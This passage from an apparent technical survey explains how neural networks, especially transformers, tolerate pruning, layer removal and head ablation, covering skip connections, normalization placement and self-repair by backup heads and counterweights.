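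The halved model had a perplexity of 20.78, and fine-tuning improved this only to 20.56, so nearly all of its performance had survived the lesion. The intact model scored 18.3, but on a different set of test passages. Transformers trained without LayerDrop did poorly when the team removed layers in the same way. This is stronger evidence that training can create lesion tolerance than most pruning results provide, because the architecture was the same and the score did not depend on retraining.

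LayerDrop also qualifies what Morcos and colleagues found with shuffled labels. It removed a fifth of the layers at a time during training, yet the model still worked with half of them removed. Training with a higher rate still gave better results when Fan and colleagues planned to remove many layers. Removing the whole first half or the whole second half was particularly harmful, and the first and last layers were the most important individually. Many current models still work after losing some layers even though they weren't trained this way, for reasons related to their skip connections.

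### Pruning the weights that matter least

The simplest way to prune a network, called magnitude pruning, is to remove its smallest weights. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes a method that trains a network, deletes every connection whose weight is below a threshold, and retrains what is left.

Even if magnitude pruning removes most of a network's weights with little harm, the remaining weights may have no backups. For example, a unit might have 100 inputs, all equal to 1, with a weight of 1 on one input and 0.001 on each of the other 99, for a total of 1.099. Deleting the 99 small weights lowers the total by 9%, while deleting the large one lowers it by 91%. An engineer could prune 99% of this unit's connections and conclude that it is highly redundant, but it would still depend on a single weight. Magnitude pruning shows how many connections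 contribute little, but random and targeted lesions are better tests of whether anything else in the network can replace the connections that contribute a lot.

Small weights can also be important. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 contributes ten times as much as a weight of 1 on an input of 0.5. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, makes a similar point about whole neurons and scores them by their contribution to how a layer rearranges the similarities between neurons. In a small digit-reading network, ablating high-scoring groups reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than ablating low-scoring ones. This small difference shows only that the score predicts some of the damage.

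Two common methods for pruning language models, Wanda and SparseGPT, take the inputs into account. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT looks for weights whose removal changes their layer's output least, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Both are one-shot methods, meaning they prune a trained model quickly, using a small sample of text and no further training.

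*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. The table gives the model's perplexity, which was 5.47 before pruning.

| Weights removed | Smallest weights | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 50,000 | 77 | 28 |
| 80% | about 110,000 | 2,226 | 119 |
| 90% | about 48,000 | 6,477 | 1,369 |

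Removing the smallest 70% of this model's weights raises its perplexity above 32,000, which is what it would get by assigning equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Removing 70% of the weights with SparseGPT does much less damage, but the model's average accuracy on seven question-answering tests still falls from 60% to 42%.

Smaller cuts do far less harm. For the same model, *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports perplexities of 5.9 to 6.3 across five one-shot methods with half the weights removed, and 7.9 to 18.2 with 65% removed. The model can evidently do without half its weights if the method chooses them well. Because these methods look for the weights whose removal does the least harm, their results are closer to a best case than to the effect of random damage.

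### Immediate damage and recovery

Only a pruned network's accuracy before retraining measures its lesion tolerance, and the network that does best before retraining can differ from the one that does best afterwards. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* compares two penalties that keep weights small during the original training. Penalizing the weights' absolute values (L1) gave better accuracy immediately after pruning, but penalizing their squares (L2) gave better accuracy after retraining.

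Retraining can also rescue models that pruning has almost destroyed. After Wanda removed 90% of the weights in Llama-2-7B, Randrianantenaina and colleagues retrained all the remaining ones, which lowered perplexity from 6,477 to 31. Their own method, which removes the weights in 32 stages and trains a small share of the remaining ones between stages, reached 21. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a perplexity of 5,619 after SparseGPT removed 95% of the weights, but 13.48 after gradual pruning to the same level with much more training. A gradually pruned network can adapt between small cuts, so its final perplexity is weak evidence of how well the original would work if it lost all those weights at once.

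A damaged network that recovers with retraining may have kept most of its knowledge, or it may have learned the task again. Hinton and Plaut distinguished these possibilities by testing associations that they had left out of retraining. Xu and colleagues instead compared two networks of the same reduced shape. They made one by training an eight-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, pruning it and retraining it on 50 billion more. They trained the other from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens.

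After pruning with Wanda removed half its weights, the model averaged 68.1% on eight tests, while the one that started from random weights averaged 61.6%. The randomly started model reached only 67.2% even when trained on all 250 billion tokens, so the pruned model had clearly kept something useful. When Xu and colleagues removed whole layers or narrowed them, the advantage over a random start shrank as they removed more. It vanished once about 81% was gone, which in one version left only 2 of 32 layers. At that point, a good score after retraining is no evidence that anything from the original model survived.

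*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) trains a network, removes its smallest weights, resets the remaining ones to their values from before training, and trains the reduced network again. Some of these reduced networks, called winning tickets, reach about the same accuracy as the full network in about the same number of training steps.

This result shows that the task does not need all the full network's connections, provided the right ones remain and start from the right values. The winning ticket learned the task without the other connections, so its success does not show that the trained full network could lose them without harm. Finding a ticket in this way also requires training the full network first. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scaling to larger models as open problems.

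### Where damage hurts most

The share of weights removed means little unless we know where in the network they were. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) lesioned AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, one layer at a time. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. The intact network's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of images.

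Randomly cutting half the weights in the first layer reduced this to 26.9%. The same cut in the second layer left 60.7%, and in any one of the next three layers at least 70.8%. AlexNet lost less than 30% of its performance when Cheney and colleagues cut more than 70% of the weights in one of the upper layers, but it fell to near chance when they made the same cut in the first layer.

AlexNet's first layer holds only about 35,000 of the network's roughly 60 million weights, so cutting 50% of that layer's weights removes far fewer than the same cut in almost any other layer. Removing them does more damage because every later layer depends on what the first one extracts from the image. Morcos and colleagues also found that ablations in early layers did more harm in all three image networks they tested.

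Cheney and colleagues also compared deleting whole filters with cutting the same share of weights at random across a layer. Deleting filters almost always did more damage. They suggest that a filter missing some connections still detects part of its feature, whereas a deleted filter may have no copy elsewhere in the network.

Cutting 80% of the weights in AlexNet's first two dense layers reduced performance by less than 5%. Cheney and colleagues credit dropout, which AlexNet's designers had used in exactly those layers. This is plausible, but those layers are also by far the largest in the network, and they didn't test an AlexNet trained without dropout.

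Early layers can be especially fragile in language models too. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) lesioned six parts of DistilBERT, a small transformer, fine-tuned to find names in text. Removing connections from the earliest parts quickly degraded performance, while the latest parts tolerated much heavier pruning. But the final layers are not always so expendable, as the model trained with LayerDrop showed.

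### What average accuracy hides

How well a network tolerates damage can depend as much on its task as on where the damage occurs. For their main experiments, Jankowski and colleagues trained a separate small network to tell apart each pair of handwritten digits. As they removed more of the smallest weights, without retraining, a network that distinguished 7 from 9 lost accuracy much sooner than one that distinguished 0 from 7.

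A harsher lesion replaced every weight with +1 or −1, keeping only its sign. Networks trained to distinguish 0 from 3 lost little accuracy, but those trained to distinguish 1 from 7 fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy had been above 98% for every digit before the lesion, so it did not predict this difference.

These were different networks, so the results do not prove that one pruned network would lose its hardest distinctions first. But within a single network, Bullinaria's irregular items did fail first unless they were much more frequent in training. It is reasonable to expect rare or easily confused cases to fail first in a larger model too, and to check them separately after pruning.

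Damage can be serious and still have little effect on a network's average accuracy. In AlexNet, each of the 1,000 output units represents one class of image. If a unit is deleted, the network can no longer give that class as an answer, so it gets every image of that class wrong, but its overall accuracy drops by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

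## Why can a whole layer often be removed from a network with skip connections?

Fan and colleagues' language model survived the loss of half its layers because they had skipped layers at random throughout its training. Many networks can lose a layer without any such preparation if they have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. With input x and the layer's own computation f, the output is

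y = x + f(x).

With a skip connection, a layer's output is y = x + f(x), so deleting f leaves x. Later layers lose what f would have added, but they still receive everything that earlier layers put into x. In a plain chain such as AlexNet, the output is y = f(x), so the signal can only pass through f. Deleting f either stops the signal or, if the experimenter connects the layers on either side, gives the next layer inputs in a form it was not trained on.

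Suppose a layer's input x is 10 and the correct output is 10.5. With a skip connection, the layer outputs x + f(x), so f only has to supply 0.5, and deleting it causes an error of about 5%. Without a skip connection, f has to produce the whole 10.5, and deleting it leaves an output of zero. The protection depends on f being small relative to x. If the correct output were −10, deleting f would leave an output of 10 even with the skip connection.

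### Counting paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied ResNets, image classifiers made of blocks with skip connections. At each block, the signal can go through the block's layers or around them. Two blocks give four paths: around both, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting a block removes the half of the paths that run through its layers and leaves the other 2ⁿ⁻¹. A network without skip connections has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

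"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" compared a 110-layer ResNet, made of 54 blocks, with a 15-layer VGG network, which is a plain chain. Both sorted small photographs into ten classes. Every VGG layer had the same width, so that the layers on either side of a deleted one would still fit together. Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image, where a deletion did modest harm. A 200-layer ResNet gave similar results on a much larger set of photographs. Training a ResNet with random blocks missing made it only slightly more tolerant of deletions.

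The comparison slightly favors the ResNet, because one block is 1/54 of that network, while one layer is 1/15 of VGG. But removing one layer erased everything VGG had learned, which is hard to attribute to the difference in depth.

When Veit and colleagues deleted more and more blocks at random, the ResNet's error rose smoothly, from about 6% with all 54 blocks to about 20% with ten removed. With 20 removed, performance dropped severely. They compared the smooth rise to the behavior of an ensemble, a group of networks whose combined predictions get gradually worse as networks are removed.

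The share of paths lost is a poor guide to the damage. Deleting ten blocks leaves only one path in 1,024, yet the network still classified about four in five images correctly. Veit and colleagues argue that the network relies mostly on short paths, which are more likely to survive because a path is lost if any of its blocks is deleted. After ten random deletions, 34% of the five-block paths survive, as do 10% of the ten-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths. When they measured the signal that training sends back through the network, nearly all of it came along paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which kept the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

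The comparison with an ensemble is also loose, because the paths share their blocks and what a block adds depends on everything already in x. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers the comparison some support. A 14-layer network with ten parallel computations in each block had an error of 6.42%, almost the same as the 6.37% of a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of weights. The task evidently doesn't need 110 layers in sequence. But the 14-layer network was shallow throughout training, so its result is only weak evidence about how far the blocks of a trained deep network depend on each other.

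### Removing layers from transformers

Transformers have skip connections around both the attention block and the MLP block of every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the deletion test on them. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer of ResNets unusually important. If the first layer is deleted, the next layer receives little except the raw input. Some early layers also create a few enormous activations that the rest of a language model relies on.

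Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and process the patches as tokens. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that these models also tolerate the removal of almost any single layer. The later layers change the patch tokens very little. They mostly gather information into one extra token that the model uses to classify the image. Classification depends on this gathering, even though any one of the layers can be removed.

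Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed several layers at once, choosing those whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as their input on a sample of images. DINOv2, an image model with 40 blocks, lost less than 1% of its accuracy when they removed a fifth of its blocks without retraining. As with Wanda and SparseGPT, this result is close to a best case because the parts to remove were selected rather than chosen at random.

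DINOv2 was the deepest of the five models Viespoli and Nanni tested (the shallowest had 12 blocks), so it had the most layers to spare. Developers also trained the models differently, so depth may not fully explain the results. Removing whole blocks from DINOv2 did less harm than removing only attention or only MLP parts. The two halves of a block may learn to work together, so that half a block gets input it was never trained on, but Viespoli and Nanni did not test this.

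### Where the normalization goes

Transformers also contain normalization steps, which rescale a list of numbers to a standard overall size. There are two common places to put them. The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition (Post-LN), while most current language models normalize only the copy that a block reads (Pre-LN). Writing N for normalization, the two updates are

Post-LN: y = N(x + f(x))

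Pre-LN: y = x + f(N(x)).

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) explains why this small change matters so much in deep models. Suppose x has size 1 and f adds an independent update of the same size. Because the two are independent, they are at right angles, so by Pythagoras their sum has size √2. Post-LN then divides the sum by √2 to bring its size back to 1, which shrinks the old contents of the stream to 71% of their previous size. After ten such steps, only 1/32 is left. The training signal shrinks by the same factor on its way back to the early layers, which makes deep Post-LN models hard to train.

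Pre-LN does not normalize the residual stream on the skip path, so the skip connection carries it forward at full size. Deleting a block therefore changes the stream only by removing that block's contribution and its effects on later blocks. The drawback is that the stream's magnitude keeps growing with depth.

### Why later layers might matter less

In the idealized case where every Pre-LN block adds an independent update of size 1, the squared sizes add up, so the stream has size √k after k blocks. The fourth block receives a stream of size √3 and changes it by 58% of its size. The 64th receives a stream of size √63, about 7.9, and changes it by only about one eighth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) use this growth to explain why later layers should contribute less in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. Larger weights in the later layers could offset this, but most developers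 train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

Dilution makes late layers less important to the computations of other layers, but it doesn't make their own contribution to the output any smaller. At the end of the 64 blocks, the stream contains all 64 updates, each still of size 1, so deleting the first block or the last directly removes the same amount. Deleting the first block also affects the 63 later blocks, which read a stream containing its update, while no block reads the last one's update.

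Real updates aren't independent, either. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of a layer's update relative to the stream held steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Layers in much of the first half tended to erase what was already in the stream, while those in the second half tended to strengthen it. Strengthening makes the stream grow faster than independent updates would, so each later update is a smaller fraction of it. If all 64 updates were the same size and pointed the same way, the last would increase the stream's size by 1/63 without changing its direction.

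Deeper models may also tolerate the loss of a layer because each layer does less. Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model trained separately, with a linear formula for each pair of layers. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread much the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

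### Why removal tests disagree about late layers

Csordás and colleagues tested the importance of layers by skipping one at a time while Llama 3.1 70B read school-level math problems, and recorded how much the update of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it. In another version, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on predictions after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed these predictions, unless it was one of a few layers at the very top. But late layers mattered as much as early ones to the prediction for the current token.

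Chen and Wei seem to have found the opposite. They removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each, and measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Removing a layer at the start raised perplexity above 10,000. Beyond those first layers, removing a deeper layer did more damage, so they concluded that the shallower layers are redundant. Two models they trained themselves, one with Pre-LN and one with their own form of Post-LN, showed the same pattern.

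Both results can be right, because they measure different things. Csordás and colleagues mostly measured a layer's influence on other layers and on later tokens, and a late layer has few layers left to influence. Perplexity depends on the exact probability that the model gives to the next token, which late layers mainly adjust. The many layers after an early layer can also make up for some of the damage when it is removed, while the damage from removing a late layer reaches the output almost directly.

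Tests that score only the model's chosen answer can miss damage that shows up in perplexity. Suppose an intact model gives the right word a probability of 0.8, and a lesion lowers this to 0.4 while the next most likely word gets 0.3. The model still picks the right word, so its accuracy is unchanged, but perplexity on that word doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. This would fit Roll and colleagues' finding that damage to roughly the last third of their models produced almost no language symptoms. Csordás and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its multiple-choice exam results but did affect its performance in mathematics. Late layers seem less important for choosing an answer or building intermediate results, but necessary for getting the probabilities right.

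Each layer adds to the network's output and also feeds other layers. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) separated these two roles by running stretches of neighbouring layers in Llama 2 7B in parallel. All the layers in a stretch read the same input and the model added up their outputs, so every layer still contributed but none could use the results of others in the stretch. The intact 32-layer model had a perplexity of 6.2. Running layers 17 to 27 in parallel raised it only to 9.3, and putting layers 15 to 25 in random order raised it only to 9.1.

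Deleting stretches of layers did more harm, and Calvo González and colleagues could remove only a few before perplexity rose significantly. The middle layers of this model evidently compute something the model needs, even though they hardly depend on one another's results. The same seems to be true of the late layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Running layers in pairs worked best. Pairing layers 4 to 29 reduced the model from 32 steps to 19, and its perplexity was still 9.1.

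### Grown and looped models

Two models with the same architecture can differ in which layers they can lose without much harm. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, started with a shallow model and, at intervals during training, inserted copies of four layers from its middle. The copies then learned separately from their originals. The finished model had 24 layers and 1.7 billion weights, the same as a model trained at full depth from the start, and predicted text about as well.

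On a task that requires keeping track of the values of variables, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers therefore did much more harm to the grown models. But the grown models were more robust when Kapl and colleagues swapped two stretches of layers. Swapping stretches of eight layers in the middle lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to chance, while the grown models still did better than chance.

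Reversing the order of four consecutive layers hurt the grown models more than swapping did, especially when the four layers straddled the boundary between two copied blocks. This is probably because the blocks have similar functions but the layers within each block have different ones, so reordering whole blocks does less damage than reordering the layers inside them.

A looped model uses the same layers several times. In *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), one model passes the stream through four layers six times, for 24 steps in total. Like the grown models, it used its late steps more than an ordinary model did, and its stream grew more slowly. But swapping a single layer in the middle hurt it considerably more than it hurt the ordinary or grown model. A version with four separate layers at each end and a loop only in between tolerated swaps as well as those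 two did.

These experiments changed only the order of the steps. Damage to the weights of a looped layer would affect every pass through it (six in the fully looped model), so such models might be especially fragile to weight damage, but this has not been tested.

Engineers have also tried to fix dilution by changing the normalization. LayerNorm scaling multiplies the normalized input of block ℓ by 1/√ℓ, which slows the stream's growth. In the idealized case, though, it also makes late updates smaller. If a block's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the 64th block adds an update of size 1/8 to a stream of size 2.2, changing it by about one seventeenth, compared with one eighth without the scaling. Training could offset this, but apparently did not in the 2025 experiments, where the model with LayerNorm scaling used its late layers less than the ordinary model did.

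### Making layers useful makes some of them harder to lose

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten architectures at a fixed size of about 400 million weights, in shapes from shallow and wide to deep and narrow. Ordinary Pre-LN models got worse as they became deeper, while Full AttnRes and hyper-connections (HC) improved steadily. Full AttnRes lets each layer take its input from a learned mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. HC replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones and learns how to mix them.

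The table gives the prediction loss (lower is better) at two depths. The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. The first of these columns gives the share of pairs in which skipping the earlier layer strongly changed the later layer's update, and the second gives the share in which swapping the two layers strongly changed the loss.

| Architecture | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Skipping matters | Order matters |
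|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |

In the Pre-LN models, the later layers hardly depended on one another, and extra depth brought no benefit. This suggests that some layers may be removable with little harm because they contribute little. The grown models fit this explanation. They relied more on their late layers, and the better of the two kinds scored 48.0% on a set of simple reasoning tasks, against 34.6% for the ordinary model.

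Chen and Wei's design, KEEL, is a form of Post-LN that strengthens the skip connection and also normalizes what each block reads. KEEL did better than Pre-LN on most benchmarks, but removing its shallow layers did more harm than removing Pre-LN's. Wang and colleagues found no such extra dependence between KEEL's later layers. But they looked at a different part of the model and trained on about 8 billion tokens, compared with Chen and Wei's 250 billion. Chen and Wei advise against using KEEL with little data.

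The trade-off isn't strict, since a network can apparently make good use of its depth and still tolerate the removal of most single layers. When Wang and colleagues removed single layers and tested the models on science questions, Full AttnRes was sensitive to removals across a wide range of depths. In HC, as in Pre-LN, removing the first layer did by far the most harm, and removing most of the later ones did only modest harm. Yet HC had the lowest loss of the three models and clearly benefited from being deeper. Its parallel streams may give later layers other ways to reach earlier results when one layer is missing.

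A layer may also be dispensable for one task but not for another. For each of 12 image datasets, Viespoli and Nanni searched for the best set of layers to remove, training only a new output layer each time. Removing these layers reduced computation by an average of 13% to 27%, depending on the architecture, and changed average accuracy by −0.3 to +1.0 percentage points. The best set of layers differed between datasets, so a model pruned for one kind of image may not work as well on others.

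## Do other parts compensate when one part is removed?

Skip connections carry the rest of the signal past a deleted layer. In transformers, later components often change their output too, which makes up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, although the name suggests more purpose than the evidence supports. It may reflect redundancy, where a spare component takes on the lost function, but it may also happen without redundancy, when a component that had been counteracting the removed one has less to counteract.

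### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. It computes the logits from the final residual stream, which is a running sum. Apart from a normalization step, each logit is therefore also a sum, with one contribution from each head or MLP block. A part's direct effect is its contribution to the correct token's logit. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when an experimenter ablates the part and lets the rest of the model run.

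Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the part's direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and something else in the model must have supplied that 0.3. This may be surprising, because later parts that use the head's output would be expected to do worse without it, lowering the logit by more than 0.5.

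### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first clear case of compensation came from a sentence-completion task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is the indirect object, Mary. The model's score, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, averaged 3.56.

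They traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a set of parts and connections said to carry out one behavior. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. Three "name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output, while two "negative name movers" lower the logit of the name they attend to.

When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now raised the correct name's logit, and the team called the eight strongest "backup name movers". These eight already behaved differently from one another in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally, and two mostly copied the repeated name.

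Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had trained the model to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout or layer skipping. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may strengthen it.

### The Hydra effect

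McGrath and colleagues gave their model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They applied resample ablation to one block at a time and measured how the direct effects of all later blocks changed. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 greatly increased the direct effect of the attention block in layer 20, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

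They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, and lower it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, this change and the compensation by attention blocks together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention blocks did more of the compensating after ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP blocks lowering the logit less.

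### Measurements on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda used a million tokens of training text from Pythia-1B, a model with one billion weights. They ablated every attention head in the model, one at a time. Many heads had a total effect smaller than their direct effect, and heads in the later layers of other model families showed the same pattern.

The repair was usually incomplete and very uneven. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, where ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda therefore considered any overall repair rate misleading.

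Some of the repair needs no reaction from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its size (LayerNorm). Removing a head that pointed the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. S then falls to S′, and everything that remains is scaled up. If nothing else reacts, the right token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

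If the logit was 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalization alone has made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5. On the tokens where each head mattered most, normalization made up for an average of around 30% of the head's direct effect across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

Another share of the compensation came from a few MLP neurons that had been opposing the ablated head. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 MLP neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect. In a smaller Pythia model, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

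Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, in which the stream holds a draft answer and each layer corrects some of its remaining errors. If an early head does not move the name, a later head moves it instead. In support, they found that the backup name movers start moving names when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But other parts don't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token.

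### Copies and counterweights

Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), one of the negative name movers, can appear to repair damage when it stops opposing a prediction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that this head mainly suppresses tokens that earlier parts of the model already predict and that have appeared before in the text. If an experimenter ablates the heads that predict such a token, head 10.7 has nothing to suppress. This accounted for 39% of self-repair in a narrow task.

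In a simple example of the two kinds of compensation, a main part adds 1 to the output. A spare copy adds nothing while the main part works and adds 1 when the main part is missing. A counterweight subtracts 0.7 while the main part works and stops subtracting when the main part is missing.

| Ablated | Output with a spare copy | Output with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.3 |
| Main part | 1 | 0 |
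| Later part | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, ablating the main part lowers the output by less than its direct effect of 1. Ablating only the later part distinguishes the two networks, because the output stays the same if that part is a copy and rises if it is a counterweight. When the main part is ablated, a copy can replace its whole function, but a counterweight can restore only the amount it had been subtracting from the output.

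### Every ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one, which is already present in the intact model. They had four models of seven to nine billion weights judge statements true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the verdict.

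They place every ablation of the core on one scale. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its twin, m is the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin, so that m = 4 and Δ = −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives λ = 1. Setting it to 4 gives λ = 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to 2 gives λ = −1, the twin's signal. Zeroing the neuron gives λ = −2, which goes past the twin's value. For a pair with activations of 5 and 3, zeroing gives λ = −4. The same ablation can therefore produce a different λ for every pair of statements.

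Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron, or other direction in the model's weights, helped the right verdict at each dose. They call this contribution E and found that, for doses between 1 and −1, it roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. If γ is positive, the direction is a relay that passes on the core's signal. If γ is negative, the paper calls the direction a counterweight.

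One neuron in Mistral 7B has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. It contributes −0.79 with the core intact and −0.39 at λ = 0, so it works against the right verdict in both cases. Its response to the core has not changed, but a researcher who compared only its contributions before and after would count the 0.40 rise as repair.

Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They had selected directions linked to words about truth and falsehood, so this ratio may not hold for the models as a whole. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. This counts against the idea that a part stays idle until the core fails and then switches on. However, slightly curved lines predicted the same responses even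 better, and the response levelled off beyond λ = −1.

Ahmad and colleagues found that renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions they checked for it. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream, while deleting a part usually does. The 4.5% bound therefore doesn't apply to ordinary ablations.

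They also tested the law on GPT-2 Small's name circuit. A change to two of the name movers could reach ten heads. Seven of these followed the law, all with a negative γ, and five of the seven were backup name movers. Head 10.7 had the strongest response, at −0.89, seven times the next largest.

A negative γ does not by itself show that a part is a counterweight, because a part can have one without ever opposing the right answer. Another Mistral neuron has an own value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing while the core is intact and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone, as a backup would. The law describes this as a standing contribution that the core normally cancels. That may be right, but the neuron still supplies something new after the lesion. The law has also been tested on only two tasks, each with a one-word answer.

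### How much each kind contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of compensation on the same name task. When they zeroed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, total repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32, changes in all other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51, and normalization supplied 0.14. The 0.51 is a net figure, so backups could have contributed more if other parts were harmed. They could also have contributed less, because the figure may include changes in opposing parts that were not classed as suppressors.

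A further test suggests that the suppressing heads and the backup heads respond to different things. The team blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected later heads but left the rest of the model's access to it intact. The suppressing heads still weakened, so they respond to that output directly. The backup heads hardly changed, which suggests that they respond to wider changes that a full ablation causes.

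How models compensate varies even when they are trained on the same data. Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models. In the 410-million-weight model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression, while in the one-billion-weight model, nearly all of it came from other attention heads. Both models ended up slightly more confident in the right name than before the removal. In the 12-billion-weight model, the output fell by 0.58 logits.

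The largest model had only 0.2 logits of suppression to release, compared with 1.1 in the smallest. Its backup heads still helped, since holding them at their normal output increased the damage by another 0.30 logits. A small model's tolerance to losing these heads therefore doesn't reliably predict a larger model's. Further training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of one name mover grew during fine-tuning on the name task.

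### Joint ablations

Removing several parts together can reveal spare copies that single ablations miss. If either of two copies is enough to perform a function, the network loses that function only when both are removed, so the joint damage is greater than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

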